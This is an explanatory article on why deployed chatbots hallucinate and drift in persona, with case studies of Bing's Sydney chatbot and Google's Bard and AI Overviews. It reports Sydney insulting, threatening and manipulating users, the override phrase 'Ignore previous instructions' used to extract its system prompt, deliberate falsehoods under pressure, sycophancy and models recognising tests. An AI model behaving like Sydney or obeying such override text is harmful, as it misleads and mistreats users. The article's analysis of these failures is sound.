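# Hallucination and unstable persona in deployed chatbots: causes, release speed and remedies

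## How a chatbot is trained, given a character and released

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. People use chatbots to look things up, write, program and talk through personal troubles.

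Users of a new chatbot tend to notice quickly if it states falsehoods with confidence, or if its character becomes something the developer did not intend, such as fawning or quarrelsome. Both faults come from how developers train these systems, usually without any single coding error, and they reach the public because the checks before release missed them.

### From question to answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. Kalai is a computer scientist and one of the publication's contributors. Most of the process that produces such an answer takes place long before anyone asks the question.

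Training begins with pretraining. The developer gives the model the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and the model predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation more probable. Predicting text well requires more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28.

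A model cannot work out the title of a dissertation from a general rule, because the title is an isolated fact. It may appear only a few times in the training text, which does not label statements as true or false. The model does thoroughly learn what computer-science dissertation titles usually look like. OpenAI's researchers have argued mathematically that some errors about such facts follow from pretraining itself.

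A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. It might follow the one about Kalai with four more trivia questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's next turn. Post-training then improves those turns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. First, the model trains on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for such things as correctness, safety or whether users like the reply. The choice and weighting of these signals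 shape how the assistant behaves. If a wrong title scores no worse than an admission of ignorance, and a lucky guess scores better, training will favour guessing a title over admitting ignorance.

The broad training sequence has stayed the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the same steps. It lists the raw material as public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively.) The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the training summary for their November successors.

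Before the model reads the user's question, it reads the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps put one at the start of every conversation to supply current information, such as the company's latest products, and to encourage habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it periodically and uses other versions when web search is on. The revisions do not apply to products that outside developers build on the same model through its programming interface, so one model can behave somewhat differently in two products.

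The conversation so far comes next in the input. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the program around it resends the earlier messages each time, along with any notes from a memory feature and the user's standing instructions. If the user said ten minutes ago that Kalai probably wrote about robotics, that remark is now part of the input.

Some chatbots use retrieval, which means they fetch documents, often by web search, and place them in the model's input before it answers. For example, a library's catalogue entry would supply Kalai's title. The model then reads instead of recalling, which helps a lot when the search finds the right page but may not help at all when it finds a bad one.

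To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The program picks a piece, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Because the pick normally involves some chance, asking three times for the title of a dissertation can produce three different titles. The model produces a title because one is likely to follow the words "the title of the dissertation is". Without retrieval, no step in the loop checks that title against a record.

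### Hallucination and its neighbours

Those three titles are hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a language model states confidently. The model could instead have abstained, meaning it could have declined to answer or said that it did not know.

Chatbots also make other kinds of errors, which need different remedies. In a reasoning error, the question contains all the information the model needs, but the model gets a step wrong. Marks and colleagues mention models that rank 9.11 above 9.9 or cannot count the Rs in "strawberry". An outdated fact is one that has changed since the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The software developer Simon Willison compared two of Anthropic's system prompts and noticed that the one for Claude 4.6 had to state who the president of the United States was. Without that line, the model would deny that Donald Trump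 was president, partly because of the cutoff and partly because it had learned of his false claim to have won in 2020. Version 4.7 had a later cutoff, and Anthropic dropped the line.

A chatbot can also misread a document it has been given, for example by summarising a contract's sixty-day notice period as thirty days. Anthropic measures this separately as "input hallucination", which includes distorted accounts of files, results from software tools and the user's earlier messages. Many researchers simply call it hallucination. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, applies the term to any credible-looking output that is factually wrong or unfaithful to the supplied text. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates intrinsic errors, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or reality.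 Under that scheme, the dissertation titles are extrinsic errors and the contract summary is an intrinsic one. The broad use of the term mainly causes problems when people compare hallucination rates that count different things.

A model can also produce a deliberate falsehood, a claim that its own reasoning has identified as false. Anthropic tests for this with the MASK benchmark, which elicits the model's belief and then applies pressure to contradict it. Under system prompts that pushed for conspiracy theories, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was fake after recognising in its written reasoning that the claim was false. Terminology is inconsistent here too, and *HACK* (2025) classes answers that depart from a model's internal knowledge as "dishonest" hallucinations. A user usually cannot tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake, since the sentence looks the same either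 way. Distinguishing them requires examining the model's reasoning or questioning it repeatedly under different conditions.

### One character out of many

A persona is the stable set of traits, tone and self-description that a chatbot shows in conversation. A text predictor can have one because it learned to predict text that reflects people's traits and moods. To continue a political speech, the model has to match the speaker's manner, and to continue a quarrel on a web forum, it has to match the temper of both sides. Marks and colleagues show a story that a Claude model continued before any post-training. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes a lukewarm one. Continuing such a story requires some representation of what each character knows and wants.

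Pretraining therefore leaves a model able to write in the voices of a great many characters, including villains and cranks. Post-training selects one character, the assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues call this account the persona selection model. They find traces of the other characters in ordinary replies. When asked why humans crave sugar, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the account explains. In one rival account, the language model pursues its own goals behind the character it presents.

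Some behaviour does not fit this account well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, then apologised, which is not how people on the internet usually discuss sums. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model trying to play a coherent character and doing it poorly. They may be right, but the account is hard to disprove if behaviour that doesn't fit can be attributed to poor execution.

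Developers describe the character they want in a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that outside developers and users cannot override a few of the rules, but their instructions can change many defaults, including tone. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not fully match the document. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right response for an unintended reason, then respond wrongly in a new situation. Anthropic said in January 2026 that even the people who shape the assistant do not fully know what it is like, because its personality depends on countless associations in the training data that they do not directly control.

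### Drift within a conversation, change between versions

Persona drift is movement away from the intended persona during a conversation. The model's parameters do not change; only its input grows. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by taking snapshots of long programming sessions and putting the same unrelated questions to a model twice, once with the real session in its input and once with meaningless filler of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model given the filler would typically say it had no preferences. A model with hours of debugging in its input might pick Python and explain why. On a scale of assistant-like manner from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points in one representative session. The shift was often present at the first measurement and then persisted, so the word "drift" can suggest a slower change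 than the one that occurs.

A chatbot's persona can drift during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a Llama 2 model, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. They suggest that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows longer, an explanation that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) takes up. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracks personas through the model's internal activity, also reports much more drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding or writing.

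A chatbot's persona can also change between versions because the developer has altered the model through new post-training or changed the system prompt. Users can meet the changed character from the first message. Anthropic measures "character drift", the loss of desirable traits in very long interactions, and also compares versions trait by trait. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth. A user can often escape drift by opening a new chat, but only the developer can reverse a change between versions.

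### Where the two faults meet

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. It is a flaw of persona that readily produces falsehoods. For example, a model whose training favours agreement may confirm the user's guess that Kalai wrote about robotics and supply a robotics title, which then looks like independent support for the user's mistake. Chen and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found that sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate each correspond to a pattern of activity inside the model, so the tendency to make things up may itself be partly a matter of character.

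A false answer can also lead to further trouble, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. Marks and colleagues describe a related effect, in which a reply that opens by agreeing to a harmful request tends to go on complying because that is the most likely continuation. Similarly, a model that has insisted on an error once may insist again when the user objects. It may then turn curt or abusive, as people who keep insisting often do in the human arguments from which it learned. This mechanism is a conjecture, but Anthropic does watch for the outcome, and its audit includes a score for taking a superior, lecturing or adversarial stance toward the user.

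### The checks around a release

A chatbot update often includes many small adjustments. OpenAI tests these separately, combines them into one candidate model and then evaluates that model. The checks that follow are broadly standard, and each misses some kinds of problems.

Offline evaluation runs the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts before users see it. It is repeatable and good for comparing versions on what the prompts cover, such as mathematics, coding, factual accuracy and harmful requests. OpenAI built the safety prompts for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A test that grades one reply in a fixed dialogue is also a poor measure of drift. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts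 to the model over a long exchange.

A newer variant, described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), takes recent conversations from users who allow such use, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Across about 1.3 million conversations, its forecasts of how often undesired behaviours would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method also gets around models' ability to recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all of the traditional test material as a test, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, about the same share as for real traffic. The method misses behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it may miss faults that take several new replies to develop, since it regenerates only one. For rare and severe harms, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming, in which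 people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

In expert testing, experienced staff talk with the candidate model at length. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". An expert can notice that a model's tone is slightly off when no test measures tone. But the finding is an impression from a few people, which is hard to defend when all the test results look good.

In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions of a chatbot to different groups of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test measures what people like but detects hallucination poorly, because a user who does not know the title of Kalai's dissertation has no reason to mark down a false one. It can also mislead the developer about sycophancy, since people may enjoy flattery.

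In a staged rollout, the developer releases the new version to a small share of users first, then widens access in steps. As more people use it, requests get stranger and conversations get longer, and faults too rare for a small test begin to appear. The benefit depends on waiting long enough at each step for reports to arrive. After full release, the developer continues to monitor for faults through complaints, ratings and automated review of traffic. This monitoring covers what people actually do with the product, but users encounter the faults before the developer does.

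When developers find a problem through monitoring, the quickest response is usually to edit the system prompt, which requires no retraining but may only reduce the behaviour. A more thorough response is a rollback, which replaces the released version with an earlier one. This restores the earlier version's faults as well as its strengths, and does not correct answers that users have already received.

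## Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, and within days the chatbot showed both hallucination and an unstable persona. It used retrieval and linked to its sources. Microsoft (2023) announced that the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Microsoft's later paper on responsible AI, *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), identified the model as GPT-4.

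Microsoft launched the chatbot as a limited preview, a form of staged rollout. Anyone could try sample queries, but people had to join a waiting list for full access. Microsoft planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. The safeguards it described at the launch covered misinformation, harmful content, data safety and discrimination, but not the chatbot's character.

### From the launch to the turn limits

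Microsoft advertised the new Bing partly as a tool for extracting the main points of a long financial report and then comparing the company with a competitor in a table. Observers soon found errors in the launch demonstration, including wrong financial figures. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, reported this criticism and users' complaints about incorrect financial calculations. In response, Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much source material for questions about such figures. This would not help much if the model had already received the right page and misread it.

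The chatbot's best-known false statement was about the date. A user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film had not come out yet because it was still 2022. When the user corrected it, the chatbot called the user "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023). The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected screenshots of this and similar exchanges in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). In the *Avatar* exchange, the chatbot also suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and wrote, "You have not been a good user".

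The chatbot probably got the year wrong because its information was outdated, which a web search or the user's objection could have corrected. The quarrel that followed is consistent with the conjecture that a model that has insisted on an error may keep doing so and become abusive.

Other users obtained the chatbot's system prompt by typing commands such as "Ignore previous instructions". The rules in it included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. One user, Marvin von Hagen, posted them on Twitter. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* recounts that when he next talked to the chatbot, it mentioned the tweet and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that its rules were more important than not harming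 him.

While Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press was testing the chatbot, it complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes. It then insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to an NPR story published by WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023).

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked with the chatbot for two hours. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then went back to declaring its love.

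Microsoft gave its first explanation on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. It reported that 71% of the ratings on the chatbot's answers were a thumbs up, though that share can stay high while a small number of conversations go very badly. The post acknowledged problems in long sessions, and two days later Microsoft limited users to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the program cleared the earlier messages from the model's input.

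The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, replying that it preferred not to continue the conversation and was still learning.

### What Microsoft knew beforehand

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen, and that Gupta was "alone and powerless" and "irrelevant and doomed". *Fortune*, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. However, they closely resemble replies that users published in February, which a forger in November could not have copied.

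Another user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* recounts that the support agent who answered did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

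Gupta's complaint would have been less of a warning about Bing's new model if Gupta was using an older one. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Parakhin described gradual changes, starting with a language model called Turing-Megatron and ending with OpenAI's best model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account in a *New York Times* story that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. He said some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said the tests had used no OpenAI models. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* repeated the claim in an investigation, and Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's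 *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). This confirmation removes Microsoft's main reason for treating the Indian tests as irrelevant to the February product, though it does not prove that Gupta's replies came from GPT-4.

The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Kokotajlo was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval for the Indian test. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. The 2026 investigation likewise found that Microsoft had bypassed the board, and that OpenAI had advised against the test.

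Shaw said that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the February launch. Microsoft has also written that it and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them on GPT-4. The agreed review therefore probably took place before the launch, but probably not before the Indian test. The only evidence for the launch review is Microsoft's own statements, and an approval does not show that the reviewers tried long or hostile conversations.

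Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 against releasing the model in Bing without further training. According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, OpenAI said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. The story appeared after the launch had gone wrong, and it reflected well on OpenAI, which was competing with Microsoft for some of the same customers. Still, the reported warning was quite specific, and it matches the advice OpenAI reportedly gave about India.

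### Why the chatbot turned hostile

In its post of 15 February, Microsoft attributed the chatbot's behaviour to long conversations and imitation of the user's tone. Outside commentators also blamed poor post-training and web pages about the chatbot itself, but Microsoft did not confirm either cause. All four could have contributed.

Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at the company, repeated a week later that very long sessions could make answers less accurate or give them an unintended tone. Microsoft had the records of these conversations, so its explanation deserves some weight. But it did not say how often replies turned hostile at different conversation lengths, which would confirm or refute its explanation.

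Roose's two-hour session fits this explanation. The exchange with von Hagen does not, because the chatbot turned on him almost as soon as he had introduced himself. The Avatar exchange went wrong after a few messages, once the user disputed the year. Microsoft's own remedy also suggests that the trouble could start early. If it only began at around the fifteenth question, a limit of ten would have been enough, but Microsoft chose five. (It may simply have been cautious.)

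The effect of conversation length is also hard to separate from what users were trying to do. Someone who spends two hours asking a search engine about its feelings has different aims from someone who wants a recipe. Later experiments that control for this difference do find persona drift in long conversations, so length probably made Bing's problems worse, but they could also occur in short ones.

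Microsoft said that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not encounter it. This explanation is plausible for a text predictor trained on human quarrels. Gupta's exchange is a fair example. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) notes that Gupta grew more aggressive as the exchange went on, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it.

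Imitation of the user explains the other cases less well. The Avatar user had asked for cinema times. The chatbot declared its love to Roose although he had not declared any to it, and it returned to the subject after he had moved on to garden tools. The model may also have been imitating its own earlier replies. That would explain why bad replies continued once they had started, but not the first one.

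Bing's chatbot could search the web for its own name. By mid-February, a search could bring its leaked rules, users' screenshots and articles about its strange behaviour into the model's input. A model that reads that Sydney is hostile, or that a certain person has tried to hack it, may write replies that fit that account. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, called web results a "wild card" in the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*.

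Some cases provide good evidence for this. The chatbot mentioned von Hagen's tweet, which it could hardly have learned about in training, and complained to O'Brien about recent news coverage. Unlike length, retrieval can also make a conversation go wrong at the first message. But retrieval does not explain the Avatar exchange, and it cannot explain Gupta's, because there was little or nothing about Sydney on the web in November 2022.

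This kind of failure could also pass an accuracy check. Microsoft calls a reply "grounded" when its input sources, including web results and the recent conversation, support it. A hostile reply to von Hagen that correctly reported his tweet could therefore be well grounded.

Branwen also warned that accounts of Sydney would enter the training text of later models and enable them to imitate the character. In 2024 he wrote that people had seen Sydney-like behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. The timing is consistent with his warning, but these are anecdotes, and a model can also learn to be hostile from other writing.

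Hubinger was mainly surprised by how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be, since many of the failures in the screenshots looked new or worse than ChatGPT's. Branwen's proposed explanation was that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, without the reinforcement learning from human ratings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

Several facts support Branwen. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4, as he had guessed while this was still disputed. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months refining it before releasing it in March 2023, so Microsoft launched before that work was complete. At the launch event, Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, described how the company had prepared the model. Branwen noted that she seemed to describe only training on examples and a filter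 that could catch violent content but not stranger behaviour. The reported warning from OpenAI also concerned a lack of training.

Branwen went further and incorrectly described the missing reinforcement learning as "confirmed". The *Journal*'s sources said that the model needed more training, which could be true of a model that had already had some reinforcement learning. Microsoft has not published the details that would settle the question.

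Hubinger also raised the more worrying possibility that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger and more capable models, in which case better post-training might not have helped much. But OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later with more post-training, and it did not produce a comparable run of threats and declarations of love, which counts against Hubinger's suggestion.

Weak post-training is probably the underlying cause. People also tried to provoke ChatGPT in long conversations, but it did not behave like this on nearly the same scale. A model with a poorly established persona would be easier to push into another one, whether by a long conversation, an angry user or a web page. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial and comes partly from anonymous sources.

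### What the turn limits did

The limits prevented long conversations. A user had little time to coax the chatbot into another character in only five turns, and clearing the input stopped a quarrel from carrying over into the next session. Microsoft could also introduce the limits quickly because they required no retraining.

The limits on conversation length could not stop a conversation from going wrong in the first few turns, and they did not keep unhelpful web pages out of the input. They did not correct false statements either, except perhaps those caused by confusion late in a long session. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement was due to the limits, because Microsoft made the chatbot refuse to talk about itself at about the same time. That change alone would probably have reduced reports of bizarre exchanges.

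The five-turn limit hurt people who used the chatbot for long tasks. Someone planning a trip would have to explain the budget and dates again in every new session. The limit would have cut short at least a tenth of conversations. Microsoft had told *Fortune* that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so about one in ten had 15 or more, which is at least seven turns even if the chatbot's replies count as messages. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* update, which announced the limits, played this down by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, a threshold far above five turns.

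Users complained on social media, and Microsoft began to relax the limits within days. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that Microsoft first raised them to six turns per session and 60 per day. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reports that on 8 March Microsoft allowed ten turns per session and 120 per day. Microsoft later raised the limits to 15 and 150.

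By then, the per-session limit had reached the length at which Microsoft had first reported problems. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge of the launch, said that engineers' progress on quality had made the company confident enough to expand. If he was right, the limits were a stopgap while Microsoft improved the underlying system. Microsoft also began testing a setting that let users choose precise, balanced or creative replies, which gave them some of the control over tone it had promised in its first post.

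The limits may not have mattered much to most people. In *The New Bing and Edge*, a post about the first month, Mehdi gave an average of roughly three chats per session. But that average includes the weeks when nobody could have a long session, so it understates how long people would have liked to talk.

### Could Microsoft have found the problem in a laboratory?

Microsoft said it needed real users to find problems like these. In its first post, it argued that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, went further, telling Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi told NPR that the company had not expected people to have hours-long conversations that strayed into personal matters. He also described the bad exchanges as "literally a handful" among about a million testers.

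Microsoft had done some testing. Bird said she had been part of a red team that the company and OpenAI had put together to study the new model. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms and developed special methods to measure them.

Scott's claim is hard to accept. An employee can talk to a chatbot for two hours, and asking when a film is showing is a very ordinary test of a search engine. The web pages about Sydney are a better example of something that laboratory testing would miss, because they appeared only after the launch. Mehdi's "handful" is also a weak figure, because it includes only the exchanges that people made public, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many others there were.

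Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged to NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that a competitor releases its product first, and that it is unclear where to draw the line. He still thought that Microsoft had not released the chatbot responsibly, given how many people it would reach. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but not for being unprepared. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its release because users had got it to write racist and sexist messages.

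The Indian tests support both sides. Real users found the fault there, as Microsoft's argument would predict, and in a much smaller release than February's. But Microsoft did not act on what they reported. Parakhin said that his team had been concentrating on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security, and that the hostile exchanges came as "a genuine surprise". By then, Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's website for almost three months.

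## Google's search answers from Bard to AI Overviews

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. In an advertisement, a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. Part of Bard's answer was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers pointed out that a telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Investors were also comparing Google with Microsoft that week, so the mistake probably does not explain the whole fall.

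Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees had objected to Bard before its release. One called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that it was worse than useless and asked the company not to launch it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the head of AI governance overruled her staff's risk evaluation, which had found that Bard was not ready. She said a group of senior leaders had made the decision. Google opened Bard to the public as an experiment in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in 2024.

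An ordinary web search would have found the 2004 picture. Google's next major AI product combined a language model with web search.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Users soon posted strange ones. The most famous contained a suggestion to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza*. 404 Media traced the suggestion to a Reddit comment posted 11 years earlier, evidently as a joke.

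Google had some warning that Reddit was a risky source. Earlier that year, it had agreed to pay the forum $60 million for its content, and Reddit users responded by plotting to feed AI systems fake posts, according to Daily Dot. Google first responded to criticism by saying that the criticized answers were isolated examples and that it had tested the product extensively.

Google explained the errors more fully in *AI Overviews*, a post on its blog. Its testing had included red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on a share of real search traffic. But practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before a screenshot of the answer spread. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, which Google calls a "data void". One page that did address it was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the overview repeated it accurately.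 Google blamed the glue answer on sarcastic forum posts. It also said that the model had misread a page in a small number of cases, and that many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

The rarity of the queries is a better excuse for the answer about eating rocks than for the one about putting glue on pizza. Cheese sliding off a pizza is a common complaint, and anyone who has used Reddit knows that people joke there. Google argued, as Microsoft had a year earlier, that nothing compares with having millions of people use a product. That is true, but it does not explain why a joke on a well-known forum got through.

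Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satirical content, and restricted forum posts and similar content in answers that could give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of queries where they had not helped, and tightened the rules for health queries. These changes mostly restrict which sources the model uses and when it answers, and do little to help it recognise jokes.

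The restrictions may have been severe. According to Fortune (2024), the marketing company BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with an overview fell from 84% to 15%, but Google disputed the figures because BrightEdge's queries were not representative. The glue advice also persisted after the first repairs. 9to5Google found that overviews were now taking it from news articles about the original mistake, much as Bing's chatbot had drawn on articles about its own behaviour.

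In the same post, Google wrote that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate" as other products might, because they show only information that top web results support. If hallucinating means departing from the sources, the glue answer was not a hallucination, but the user still saw a false claim stated with confidence.

### One query, five possible errors

To produce a search-backed answer, the system first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A ranking system then picks pages that look relevant and reliable, and the program copies text from them into the model's input. The model writes a reply as usual, but these passages make some continuations much more probable. The system also attaches links to the pages that are supposed to support the reply.

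Each step can fail. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, gives an example. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum, in Kingston, Jamaica, opened on 11 May 1986. All three pages the overview linked to were flawed.

The search can fetch the wrong page. One of the three links led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs of a visit to the museum, but the page did not mention when the museum opened. A page can also be too old for the question. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) mentions that Microsoft's Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 to answer a question about the current state of bird flu.

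The page itself can be false. If a fan site gave the wrong opening year, 1987, a model that read it carefully would repeat the mistake. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain showed how easily someone can exploit this by publishing a blog post in which he won an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. Google replied that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples are searches nobody would really make. That may be true of this search, but the same trick could work for someone who wants to look like an expert on a subject people do search for.

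The model can misread a page that is correct. Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the museum's opening the day after it happened, so a model that found the report might give the publication date instead of the opening date. When a user asked which year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's own list of members, which included Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

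When sources conflict, a model may simply pick one answer instead of checking another source, or at least mentioning the disagreement, as a careful reader would. The Wikipedia article on the Marley museum gave its founding year as both 1986 and 1987, and the model picked the wrong one.

Finally, the cited page may not support the answer. If the overview had answered 1986 and linked only to the photographs on Facebook, the answer would have been right, but users could not have checked it. People can easily miss this fault because they seldom click on a link when the answer looks reasonable.

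Outsiders often cannot tell which step failed. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered in an overview that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. The search had plainly found the article, but the model may never have received it, or may have received it along with older pages and relied on those instead. Google had said in 2024 that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, and that rule evidently did not catch this query either.

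### What the audits measured

Retrieval reduces errors. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Without outside sources, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning at length before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, though unevenly, and evidence the researchers had selected also helped. A model's ability to read seems to matter less than whether it is given the right source.

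The most detailed audit of AI Overviews comes from Oumi, a startup that makes AI models for checking claims. At the request of *The New York Times*, it ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

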